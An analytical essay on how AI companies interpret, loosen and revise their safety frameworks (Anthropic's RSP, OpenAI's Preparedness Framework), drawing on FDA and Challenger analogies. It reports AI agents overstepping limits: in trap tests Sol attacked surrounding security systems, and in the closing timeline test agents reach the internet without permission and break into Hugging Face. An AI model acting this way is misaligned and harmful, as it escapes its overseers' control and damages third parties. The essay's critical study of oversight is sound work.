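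Employees' opinions are still useful, because employees use the model every day and may notice weaknesses that no test covers. Testers' impressions of the flattering GPT-4o update were a better guide than the measurements. But those testers were raising doubts about a product their employer wanted to launch, whereas Anthropic's staff were asked whether their employer could avoid stricter rules. Employees' opinions deserve more weight when they go against the company's interest than when they serve it.

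A company that has to use a survey can make it more credible by deciding in advance what to ask and how many worried respondents would stop it from concluding that the safety rule doesn't apply. It should ask everyone the same follow-up questions and publish the answers people gave before and after them. It could also survey people outside the company who have used the model extensively.

Anthropic relied on the survey and also published a separate report of about 50 pages on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. The higher level requires such a report, and Anthropic had decided to meet this requirement without first settling whether the model had reached that level. This is a sensible way to deal with a blurry threshold when the company can meet the stricter requirement.

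### The pressure to find that a model is safe

Companies often cannot accept the delay that a safety rule would impose, or believe they can't. Under Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, a model that crossed certain thresholds could have forced the company to slow down while its competitors continued. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, said it put Anthropic under "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher, who quotes Karnofsky, reports that this pressure was part of the explanation for dropping the policy's binding commitments in 2026. Karnofsky also said he did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result.

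Both statements can be true. Pressure matters most in borderline cases, where either answer would be reasonable. A company can make a series of such calls, each defensible, and still lean the same way every time. Karnofsky's inside knowledge of the decisions makes his account of the pressure valuable, but he is not a neutral judge of how well his own company resisted it.

The decision on Claude Opus 4 supports him, since Anthropic accepted stricter safeguards without being sure it had to. But those safeguards were ready at launch, so being cautious was far less of a burden than a pause would have been.

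OpenAI's decisions on GPT-5.3-Codex fit the same pattern. It concluded that the rule requiring protections against misuse applied, after spending months building them, but that the rule requiring safeguards against misalignment, which were not ready, did not. This is too little evidence to show that readiness drove the conclusions. Still, an approver who is told that a rule does not apply should ask whether the company could comply with it and, if not, examine the argument much more closely.

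Developers should therefore also build safeguards well before they expect to need them. This costs money, and some of the work may prove unnecessary, but staff can then judge a model's abilities without also deciding whether it launches.

### Settling the question before release

A rule needs a named person or group to decide what it means when people disagree. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group does this, but it also makes recommendations on releases, so it may have to interpret a rule while a launch depends on the answer. It would be better to ask for an interpretation as soon as a model seems likely to reach a threshold. OpenAI could have asked in November 2025 whether a model with High capability in cybersecurity would need safeguards against misalignment. The hospital's patient safety committee could decide, before the supplier delivers anything, that any change to how the system ranks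 messages makes it a new version.

If a rule's wording reasonably supports two readings, the organisation should follow the stricter one until it changes the text. Under that default, OpenAI would have needed the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, Google would have published new evaluations for Deep Think, and xAI would have had to count both modes of Grok 4 Fast.

This approach could let a badly drafted sentence hold up a harmless release, and companies might respond by writing weaker or vaguer rules. Mowshowitz points out that holding OpenAI to its framework punishes it for having made good commitments and for being honest about not meeting them. A waiver would reduce the problem. OpenAI could have written that it lacked the safeguards its rule required and was releasing the model anyway for stated reasons. That would have been embarrassing, but it would have kept the requirement intact for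 the next model.

The organisation should also record its reasons before the release. The record should quote the rule, give both readings of it, and state which facts the decision depends on and what would change the decision. OpenAI did part of this, and critics could dispute its interpretation only because it had published it. xAI explained its score without mentioning the limit, and Google explained itself only when someone asked. A complete record for GPT-5.3-Codex would also have named the test result that OpenAI would accept as a sign of long-range autonomy. OpenAI's staff could then have checked each later model against that result, including the two that breached Hugging Face.

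## Revising the rules

OpenAI could have edited its rule before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex instead of arguing about what the rule meant. An edit leaves a more visible record than a convenient interpretation, but it also applies to every later release.

Suppose that a week after the failed pilot, the hospital's committee raises its limit from 2 missed messages per 1,000 urgent ones to 5. The system missed 4 per 1,000, so it now appears to pass. The committee may have a good reason. Perhaps it read the old audit, in which nurses missed 5 per 1,000, and realised that it had held the system to a higher standard than its own nurses met. Or it may have chosen the new limit so that the system would pass.

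### Six questions to ask about a change

Someone who reads the committee's minutes a year later can't see its motives, but can usually answer most of these questions:

| Question | Reassuring answer | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| When did the change happen? | Before anyone knew how the system would do | After the results, or just before a release |
| Does it loosen or tighten the rule? | It tightens it | It loosens the one requirement that the system would miss |
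| What new evidence supports it? | Evidence that would persuade someone with no stake in the release | Only that the rule was hard to meet |
| Who approved it? | People who do not decide on releases | The people who want this release |
| Did the organisation announce it? | Yes, with the old and new wording side by side | Only in a footnote or a separate file |
| Does the system in hand still face the old rule? | Yes | No |

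A late change that loosens a rule can still be right. Timing is also hard to judge, because AI developers test their models throughout training, and staff may have a good idea of how a model will do weeks before anyone writes an official result.

The last question is often the most revealing. If the hospital's committee believes 5 is the right limit, it can adopt that limit for future systems and ask for a waiver for the current one. If its members lose interest in the new limit once it no longer helps the current system, they probably cared more about the approval than about the rule.

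### Anthropic's promise to define the next level

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time and ASL-3 the next level of risk. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the promise covered both the capability thresholds for ASL-4 and "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model was getting close to those thresholds. This was a good idea, because Anthropic would have written the criteria for each level before any model depended on them.

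When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, it had published thresholds for the next level but not the detailed warning signs. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which redefined the levels as increasingly strict sets of safeguards and no longer required Anthropic to define the next one in advance. In March 2025, Anthropic added a commitment to re-evaluate its thresholds whenever it moved up to a new set of safeguards.

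The timing of this change is fairly reassuring, because Anthropic made it seven months before releasing Opus 4, which makes it hard to explain as an attempt to get that model released. People outside management also help approve changes. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to hold itself accountable.

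The announcement was weaker, because Anthropic's main list of versions did not explicitly say that the company had dropped the promise, and readers had to open a marked-up copy of the policy to find out. The change also mattered in practice, because when Anthropic had to rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4 safeguards, it did not have the warning signs it had promised to have ready.

### A narrower security requirement

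Anthropic made a smaller change much closer to the launch. The ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run the model. A footnote listed the attackers it did not have to stop. At first, the only insiders on that list were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a very capable employee working for a foreign government. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it launched Opus 4, Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

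Anthropic called this a minor revision. Whether it was minor depends on how many employees count as sophisticated insiders, a group that included people with access to systems that process model weights. If most technical staff have such access, Anthropic removed a large part of the requirement.

Anthropic had a reasonable argument for the change. It applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 mainly because the model might help amateurs make weapons, and it argued that theft contributed little to that danger. Someone who needs a chatbot's help with laboratory work probably couldn't recruit an Anthropic engineer. Protecting against insiders also takes a lot of work. In the strictest version, a second person would have to inspect every command a researcher runs on the weights.

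However, criminals often break into companies by taking over an employee's account, and they may steal a model for reasons unrelated to weapons. Once the weights are circulating, amateurs can get them too. The standard also has to protect every later model until one reaches the next threshold, and those models will be more valuable to steal.

The change does badly on the six questions. It came late, it loosened the rule, and Opus 4 did not have to meet the old wording at launch. No earlier model had needed ASL-3, so Anthropic never released a model that had to meet the original requirement. Anthropic did announce the change and publish a comparison of the old and new texts.

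Anthropic may still have met the old requirement, either because its security was already good enough or because it had temporary protections in place. It could have removed much of the suspicion by saying in the announcement whether its security met the old wording. It could also have given two weeks' notice, as METR's template requires for changed limits, in which case the old footnote would still have applied on launch day.

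### Dropping the commitment to pause

The February 2026 rewrite was far larger. Under the original policy, as GovAI describes it, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic had reserved the right to revise this commitment if other developers did not make similar ones. It dropped the commitment in version 3.0.

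The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is clearest for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even the best-resourced state attackers could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, test its models' alignment and publish the findings. These steps are useful, but Anthropic could take all of them and still fall short of its own recommendation.

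Anthropic's targets are now in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which contains public goals rather than hard commitments, and the company grades its own progress. In April 2026, it reported that it had met two of these goals by launching its security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Outsiders can see whether a company has launched a project, but they can learn little from that about whether its models are secure.

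Anthropic also raised the threshold for AI research. Under the previous version, the first level was the ability to fully automate entry-level research. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence. Two weeks later it issued the new policy. In the current version, a model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automated research. Anthropic concedes that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure.

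The practical loss was smaller than the timing suggests. Anthropic appeared to move the threshold just as a model reached it, but it had already written the sabotage report that the old threshold would have required for Claude Opus 4.6, and the new policy requires Risk Reports that cover the same danger. The loss of the pause matters more because nothing in the new policy serves the same purpose.

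Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Gallagher. Holden Karnofsky gave a second reason when he described pressure to declare models safe.

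The weakest part of this explanation is the evidence. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". It knew in 2023 that it had competitors, so the risk that they would not pause was not new. The change was that the rule had become more likely to bind. However, Anthropic announced the rewrite prominently and gave its reasons, which it had done much less well with its promise to define ASL-4.

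Later edits have had mixed effects. Version 3.1 made it clearer that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but any company has that freedom, and outsiders cannot rely on it as they could on a promise. In April 2026, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

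OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 to address competitors' releases. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

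Anthropic has nearly the reverse arrangement. It promises to follow its strict recommendations when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. OpenAI needs evidence of a rival's bad behaviour to relax its stricter default, whereas Anthropic needs evidence of good behaviour to tighten its looser one. When the evidence about competitors is poor, which is likely, OpenAI's default gives the public more protection.

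OpenAI's clause also does well on timing, because the company wrote the exception and its conditions before it needed them. But the condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds. Suppose that five companies release models that could help with an attack, and that each poorly protected model gives attackers a separate 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one attack succeeds is

1 − 0.9^n

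for n such models. That is 10% with one model, 19% with two and 41% with five. The fifth company adds less than 7 percentage points, so it can say truthfully that it has made less difference than any of the others. If all five reason this way, they quadruple the original risk. In reality, attackers who fail with one model will often fail with a similar one, which makes later releases less harmful than this calculation suggests and the clause more reasonable.

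OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers, among other factors, the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. That part of the framework does not require OpenAI to announce that a rival's behaviour affected the decision.

### Other changes in the 2025 version

The same rewrite removed persuasion, the risk that models could manipulate people on a large scale, from the framework's tracked categories. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) described this as OpenAI no longer treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its new definition of severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would instead handle the problem through its usage rules and investigations of misuse.

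That is a reason to put the risk in a different document, but it is not evidence that the risk is smaller. It is also partly circular, because OpenAI wrote the criteria in the same revision that used them to exclude persuasion. The strongest argument for it is that testing a model before release may reveal little about influence campaigns, which depend on who uses the model and how.

It can be hard to tell whether a revision loosens the rules. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the new version as having stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. The critical commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the standard for High safeguards "super vague" and says it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough. Both descriptions can be accurate, because OpenAI added pages of possible safeguards and ways to test them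 but did not specify what test results are required.

OpenAI's process for approving such changes offers little reassurance. A revision goes through the same steps as a release, so the person who decides whether to release a model also decides whether to change the rules. The board can reverse a revision, but OpenAI's framework, unlike Anthropic's process, does not require the board to approve it first.

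### Astra reaches a level without written safeguards

The 2025 framework gives detailed lists of safeguards for models at the High level. For the Critical level it lists none and requires only that development halt until OpenAI has specified them. The company had no Critical models at the time and wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

It did not do so in time. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have Critical capabilities in cybersecurity. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in some training, a longer hold on the largest planned run, and new rules for isolating and monitoring models. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it rated Astra Critical and announced that the model's safeguards were sufficient for release.

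OpenAI had therefore judged the safeguards against a standard it had never published. The evidence it gave was encouraging. In tests that tried to get around the models' restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol attempted this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none, according to OpenAI. But readers cannot tell whether OpenAI would have accepted a much lower refusal rate than 91.5%, such as 80%.

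Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's obligations to its charitable mission, argues that the company improvised its safeguards when it needed them. It credits OpenAI with recognising the problem in August, but objects that a preparedness framework should change before a serious incident rather than in response to one.

OpenAI's new rules made its work more difficult. It now requires monitoring whenever Astra uses tools, and estimates that this takes computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. It also limited the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers at first. OpenAI had not specified the rule beforehand, so it added strict measures later and decided for itself that they were strict enough, which is different from relaxing an existing rule to let a model through.

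Some of those measures came from the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI could hardly have written them in 2025. However, it had 16 months between publishing the framework and the first warning about Astra. By February 2026 it was treating a released model as High in cybersecurity, so the next level was no longer remote. Even a rough draft of the safeguards for that level would have given outsiders something to compare with the ones OpenAI chose. Anthropic once promised to define each level before reaching the one below it, which would have prevented this problem, but it later abandoned that promise.

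OpenAI said on 18 August that it would "evolve" the framework, but no new version appears to have come out by early December 2026. On 28 September, it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. In November, it described its safety reviews in a blog post, without issuing a new version of its rules. It had released two versions of Astra by then.

The 2025 framework also commits OpenAI to review the document at least once a year. Not For Private Gain considers it out of date and points out that it does not reflect the company's current structure, which changed in October 2025. OpenAI may still have met the literal terms of the commitment, which require a review but not necessarily an update. It could show whether it did by publishing the date and conclusion of its last review.

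### Separate documents for the law

When California and the European Union began to regulate safety frameworks, Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a second document for legal purposes and kept the first as a voluntary policy.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework just before the Californian law took effect. Gallagher describes it as significantly thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy of the time, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. OpenAI followed in May 2026 with the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI can face penalties in California for breaking it. The company describes its older Preparedness Framework as its own approach, which sometimes goes beyond the law, and says that it "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

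OpenAI's voluntary framework and its legal document describe the most dangerous level of cyber capability in identical words. The legal document calls it Tier 3 but leaves out the framework's explicit rule about halting development. Not For Private Gain lists other differences. For example, OpenAI promises in the voluntary framework to work with outside testers when a release warrants it and they are available, but the legal document states only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input.

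The dispute over whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed safeguards against misalignment shows what this can mean in practice. The Frontier Governance Framework, published three months later, does not require those safeguards for internal use of a model with High cyber capability. If OpenAI made the same decision today, critics could still say that it had broken its voluntary rule, but it would be harder to argue that it had broken the law.

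The legal document is stronger than the voluntary framework in some respects. It covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from the voluntary framework a year earlier, although OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory. It also defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a far lower threshold than the voluntary framework's.

There are reasonable arguments for having two documents. If companies faced legal penalties for breaking any voluntary promise, they would probably delete the ambitious ones and keep only those they were sure they could meet. Anthropic also argues that legal definitions of catastrophic risk differ from its own, and says it wants to keep its policy focused on the most important measures.

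Not For Private Gain takes the thinner document as a reason to doubt that OpenAI is committed to the rest of the Preparedness Framework. That inference is too strong, because caution about legal liability would explain the difference equally well. But having two documents does make revision easier, because a company can weaken a voluntary promise without changing the document that regulators enforce. A reader who finds a reassuring rule therefore has reason to check which document contains it.

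### How much flexibility a rule can bear

One argument for flexibility is that the early rules were guesses. Anthropic's 2023 policy required its tests to include a margin, so that they would give warning well before a model scaled up sixfold could become dangerous. When Anthropic reviewed its first year, it found that the tests in one area had not been designed to establish this margin, and that nobody knew how to predict it with confidence. If the requirement had stayed unchanged, Anthropic would have had to either claim precision it didn't have or remain permanently out of compliance.

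The same review shows how flexibility can become a habit. Anthropic found four ways in which it had fallen short of its policy, including the evaluations that were three days late. In three of the four cases, it responded partly by changing or clarifying the policy. Each change had a sensible explanation, and Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the lapses. It concluded that it needed to track its compliance better and that its policies needed more flexibility. But the second conclusion is a convenient one for a company that has missed its own requirements.

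The argument about competitors is harder to answer. If a pause by one company would just give the lead to a more reckless one, keeping the promise could make everyone less safe. That depends on the company being more careful than its rivals and on its pause not influencing them, and every developer has an interest in believing both. Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

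The case against flexibility is that a safety rule matters only when it stops something. Suppose a company adopts a rule that its first nine models would have satisfied anyway. When the tenth falls short, the company revises the rule and releases the model. All ten releases complied with the rule in force at the time, but the rule never prevented anything, and it gave the people who relied on it no protection against the tenth model.

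Uncertainty about the right rule justifies changing it, but seldom justifies applying the change to a model already in testing. A developer could commit to applying looser requirements only to models whose testing begins after it announces the change, and stricter requirements at once. If the old rule turned out to be absurd, the developer could still grant a waiver for the current model and explain why. Under this policy, Anthropic would have had to either meet the original footnote on insiders for Claude Opus 4 or say publicly that it was releasing the model without doing so.

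A transition rule would not have preserved the commitment to pause, because Anthropic wanted to drop it for all future models. If the company believes it could not keep that promise, it was right to withdraw it before a model required a pause. The public should then no longer treat the policy as a reason to expect that Anthropic will stop when its safeguards fall short.

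## Approving with safety problems still open

The hospital's committee might keep its rules and acknowledge that the message-sorting system failed its pilot, but still approve it because the supplier promises to fix it within two months.

Approving the system with safety problems still open exposes patients to the risk from the first day and makes a prompt repair less likely. It looks like a fair compromise because the hospital gets the system now and expects the safety it asked for soon afterwards.

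### The cost of an open item

Suppose the hospital extends the system to all its clinics, which together receive 20,000 urgent messages a month. The system misses 0.4% of them, as it did in the pilot, and the limit is 0.2%. The number of missed messages above the limit is

20,000 × 0.002 = 40 a month

A two-month repair would mean 80 extra missed messages, and an eight-month repair would mean 320. The harm from any open safety problem depends in the same way on how many cases the system handles, how far its failure rate exceeds the limit, and how long the problem stays open.

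Both the miss rate and the repair date are uncertain. The pilot was too small to rule out a true miss rate as high as 0.79%, which would mean 118 extra missed messages a month, or 944 over eight months. If the repair is equally likely to take two months or eight, the committee should expect 200 extra misses at the pilot's rate, rather than the 80 in the supplier's plan.

Approvers often attach several conditions. If there are five, each has a 90% chance of being met on time, and they are independent of each other, the chance that all five are met on time is

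0.9^5 = 0.59

If an approval has five conditions, each with an independent 90% chance of being met on time, there is a 41% chance that at least one will be late. An approver who looks at the conditions one at a time will miss this, because each is likely to be met. For a 90% chance of meeting all five on time, each would need a chance of about 98%. In practice, the same few engineers may be responsible for several conditions. That makes it more likely that all five are met on time, but it also means that when one is late, others probably will be too.

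### Why repairs slip after launch

Once the system is in use, the supplier has to weigh fixing the fault against building new features, and its best engineers may move on to another customer. The committee can still threaten to withdraw its approval, but by then nurses have changed how they work and patients expect faster answers. The supplier knows that withdrawing the system would be far more disruptive than delaying it would have been.

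Release can also make the problem harder to detect. During the pilot, nurses labelled every message, so the hospital could count the misses. In ordinary use, the hospital may learn of a miss only when a patient complains or is harmed.

Suppose that 1 in 100 missed messages leads to an injury that someone traces back to the system. A system at the limit misses 40 messages a month, so the expected number of such injuries is 0.4, and the chance of a month with none is e^(−0.4), or 67%. For a system that misses twice as many messages, the chance is e^(−0.8), or 45%. If the committee thought the two cases equally likely, a month with no traced injuries should raise its confidence that the system meets the limit from 50% to only 60%. The committee may be tempted to conclude much more than that, and each such month makes the repair seem less urgent.

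### How often drug makers meet their conditions

Some of the best data on whether organisations meet such conditions comes from medicine. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has granted accelerated approval to some drugs for serious diseases before anyone has shown that they help patients live longer or feel better. The manufacturer shows that the drug affects a stand-in measure, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. It must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether the benefit is real, usually while the drug is on sale.

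Manufacturers often miss the deadlines for these trials. *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* (Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, 2023) covers approvals from 2012 to mid-2021. By September 2021, 100 of the required trials had finished or come due, and 54 of those were late. Manufacturers had met 27 of the late requirements, typically a year after the deadline. Another 24 were still incomplete, with a median delay of 1.8 years so far, and in the other three cases the manufacturer had withdrawn the drug for that use. The median time allowed was 3.5 years, so the deadlines were not especially tight. Deshmukh and colleagues note that manufacturers face few consequences for delays.

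*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), found that 35 of 104 approvals with unfinished trials had at least one trial past its original completion date. That rate is lower than 54%, but it includes approvals whose trials were not yet due and leaves out trials that finished late, so 54% is a better guide to how often manufacturers miss a deadline. Four of the approvals had trials between 5 and nearly 12 years late. From 2018 to 2021, two public insurance programmes, Medicare and Medicaid, spent more than $18 billion on the drugs with overdue trials.

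Many of these drugs turn out to work. Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval* counts 344 accelerated approvals up to the end of 2024, of which 54% had become full approvals, 13% had been withdrawn and 32% were still unresolved. But a delay is a bad sign. In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025) studied 102 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs that became full approvals. The median wait was 2.3 years when the confirmatory trial showed a high benefit and 3.9 years when it did not. One likely reason is that a company expecting good results has more incentive to finish its trial.

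Vague conditions cause delays too. When the FDA approved the leukaemia drug Mylotarg in 2000, it required a confirmatory trial but let the manufacturer design it. According to *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, the trial did not begin until 2004. Researchers stopped it early because the drug showed no benefit and some patients had died from its toxic effects, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug in 2010. Later trials found that a different dosing schedule helped patients, and the FDA approved a lower dose in 2017. If the FDA had specified a trial and a start date in 2000, patients might have had the safer version years earlier.

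An organisation can also drop a condition that was never met. *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies* reports on 52 confirmatory requirements for drugs that the FDA considered especially promising. By January 2024, the FDA had released manufacturers from six of them because the study was no longer feasible or would not produce useful data. Those decisions may have been sensible, but an organisation that tracks only overdue conditions will not notice the ones it has dropped.

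### The 2022 reform

In December 2022, Congress changed the rules for accelerated approval. The FDA must now set the conditions for a confirmatory study before it approves the drug, and it can require that the study already be under way, according to the USC Schaeffer Center (2025). Manufacturers must report their progress about every 180 days instead of once a year, and the FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing approval.

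Starting the trial early matters because approval makes it harder to recruit patients, who can then get the drug without joining a trial. In the study by Tibau and colleagues, the median time to full approval was 2.8 years if the confirmatory trial was under way when the FDA granted accelerated approval, and 5.6 years if it was not. Part of that gap may be because companies with better drugs start their trials sooner, but the gap is large enough to suggest the new requirement will help.

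The faster withdrawal procedure has had little testing. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) reports that manufacturers have contested only three withdrawals. Before the reform, the FDA took 11 months to withdraw its approval of Avastin for breast cancer and 30 months to withdraw Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. Under the new procedure, it took seven months to withdraw Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug. That is faster, but if the hospital took seven months to remove its system, it would miss 280 extra messages in the meantime.

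Removing a product can be hard even when there is evidence that it is dangerous. After several patients died of liver failure, the FDA demanded that the maker of Elevidys, a gene therapy for muscular dystrophy, stop shipping it. Parents campaigned to get it back, and the FDA relented and let shipments resume for patients who could still walk.

Delays seem to be getting shorter. Dardouri and DiStefano, in *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, found 24 overdue confirmatory requirements in January 2026. Half were less than about five months late, although seven were more than a year late. Deshmukh and colleagues also found 24 unfinished late trials in 2021, and their median delay was 1.8 years. The two counts cover different sets of approvals, so the comparison is rough. Cancer drugs approved since 2014 have also moved to full approval faster than earlier ones, in an average of 2.3 years instead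 of 4.3, according to Kaltenboeck and colleagues. That average makes the recent drugs look faster than they are, because it leaves out the slowest ones, which are still waiting for full approval.

The FDA still makes exceptions. In September 2025, it approved Forzinity for Barth syndrome, a genetic disorder that affects fewer than 150 living Americans, and gave the company until early 2026 to begin enrolling patients in the confirmatory study. The company had planned to pay for its trials by selling a voucher that came with the approval, so it would have struggled to start them before approval. An exception seems reasonable here, but other companies will say they cannot afford to start early either.

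### Challenger and the waived constraint

Even a condition that officially blocks a launch does little if the person in charge can waive it every time. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people on board died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets, past the two rubber O-rings meant to seal it.

Engineers had not expected hot gas to touch the O-rings in the space shuttle's boosters, but inspectors found damage after the second flight, in 1981, and more after later flights. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, NASA and Thiokol, which built the boosters, responded by increasing the amount of damage they considered acceptable. NASA did ask Thiokol to investigate, with a deadline of 30 May 1984, but in March 1985 NASA staff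 were still complaining that Thiokol had not supplied data requested in 1983.

In June 1985, inspectors took apart a booster joint from an April flight and found that the first O-ring had never sealed. Gas had eroded it to almost twice the maximum depth engineers had predicted, and had also reached the backup ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, responded by imposing a launch constraint, which required NASA to resolve the problem before the next flight or have sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on that flight.

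Mulloy then waived the constraint for six flights in a row, and again for Challenger. He told the commission that a constraint meant staff had to present data showing that the latest damage was within their experience and that their earlier reasons for accepting it still held. So the standard had weakened from showing that the problem would not happen to showing that it was no worse than before.

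NASA's rules required Mulloy's office to report launch constraints to the next level of management, but the senior officials who approved Challenger's launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers. The constraint also seems to have covered only the joint at the rocket's nozzle, while the joint that failed on Challenger was a different type, between two sections of the rocket's casing.

One of the conditions for continuing to fly probably made the damage worse. An August 1985 briefing at NASA headquarters concluded that flights could safely continue if, among other things, every joint passed a leak test at high pressure. It also called for faster work on a permanent solution. But the test could blow holes in the putty that protected the O-rings, which let hot gas through. The share of flights with damage in the nozzle joint rose from 12% to 56% after NASA first raised the test pressure,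 and to 88% after it raised the pressure again. Managers valued the test because it showed whether a ring could seal, but nobody seems to have asked whether the condition was worth its side effects.

On the evening before the launch, the forecast was about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and that flight had some of the worst damage. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a NASA official, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the company's advice.

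Thiokol's managers left the call for about half an hour to talk it over. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept objecting. A senior manager then asked Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Lund changed his position, and the company recommended launching.

Lund later said that Thiokol normally had to prove to NASA that it was ready to fly, but that night felt it had to prove it was not ready. The data were inconclusive, because gas had also passed an O-ring on a flight at 75°F. Under the usual burden of proof, that uncertainty would have been a reason to wait.

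The shuttle's record may also have reassured people. Challenger's last flight was the 25th shuttle launch, as Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* notes, and the previous 24 had all returned safely. But 24 flights without a loss show only that the chance of losing a shuttle was below about 12% per flight, with 95% confidence.

### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and called the process behind it the normalization of deviance. People gradually come to accept something they would once have considered wrong, because they have done it before and nothing terrible happened. In Vaughan's account, NASA's managers were mostly following procedures and did not think they were gambling recklessly. Each time the O-rings showed a new kind of damage, engineers analysed it, found a reason to accept it, and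 treated it as the baseline for the next flight.

This explains the years before the accident well, including Mulloy's idea of what a launch constraint required. It also suggests the simple precaution of comparing each result with the designers' original expectations as well as with the previous result. NASA would then have had to explain before every flight why hot gas was reaching the O-rings at all.

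The Rogers Commission held managers more responsible. *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre that oversaw the boosters, summarises the commission's view that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous and failed to tell senior officials. The unreported launch constraint supports this view, since staff following NASA's procedures would have reported it.

Vaughan's account also fits the last evening less well. Not everyone had come to see the damage as normal. Six months before the accident, Boisjoly had warned Thiokol in writing that the joint could fail and kill the crew. The night before the launch, the engineers at first clearly recommended against launching, and managers overruled them. Gradual acceptance may explain why those managers found the warning unconvincing, but they had heard it before they decided.

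A broader problem is that people usually apply the concept after a disaster. Many organisations accept small departures from their rules for years without an accident, and some of those rules were probably too strict. The concept gives people a reason to re-examine exceptions that have become routine, but it cannot show which ones are dangerous.

### OpenAI's decision to resume testing

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2026, when it resumed a set of tests after fixing only part of a problem. The tests measured how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and they led to the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Not For Private Gain describe the main decisions:

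| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an AI agent posting on an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Staff link suspicious activity to the cybersecurity tests but advise that stopping them "was not required" |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes an internal service, and the security team opens an incident and begins repairs |
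| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents regain access to the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
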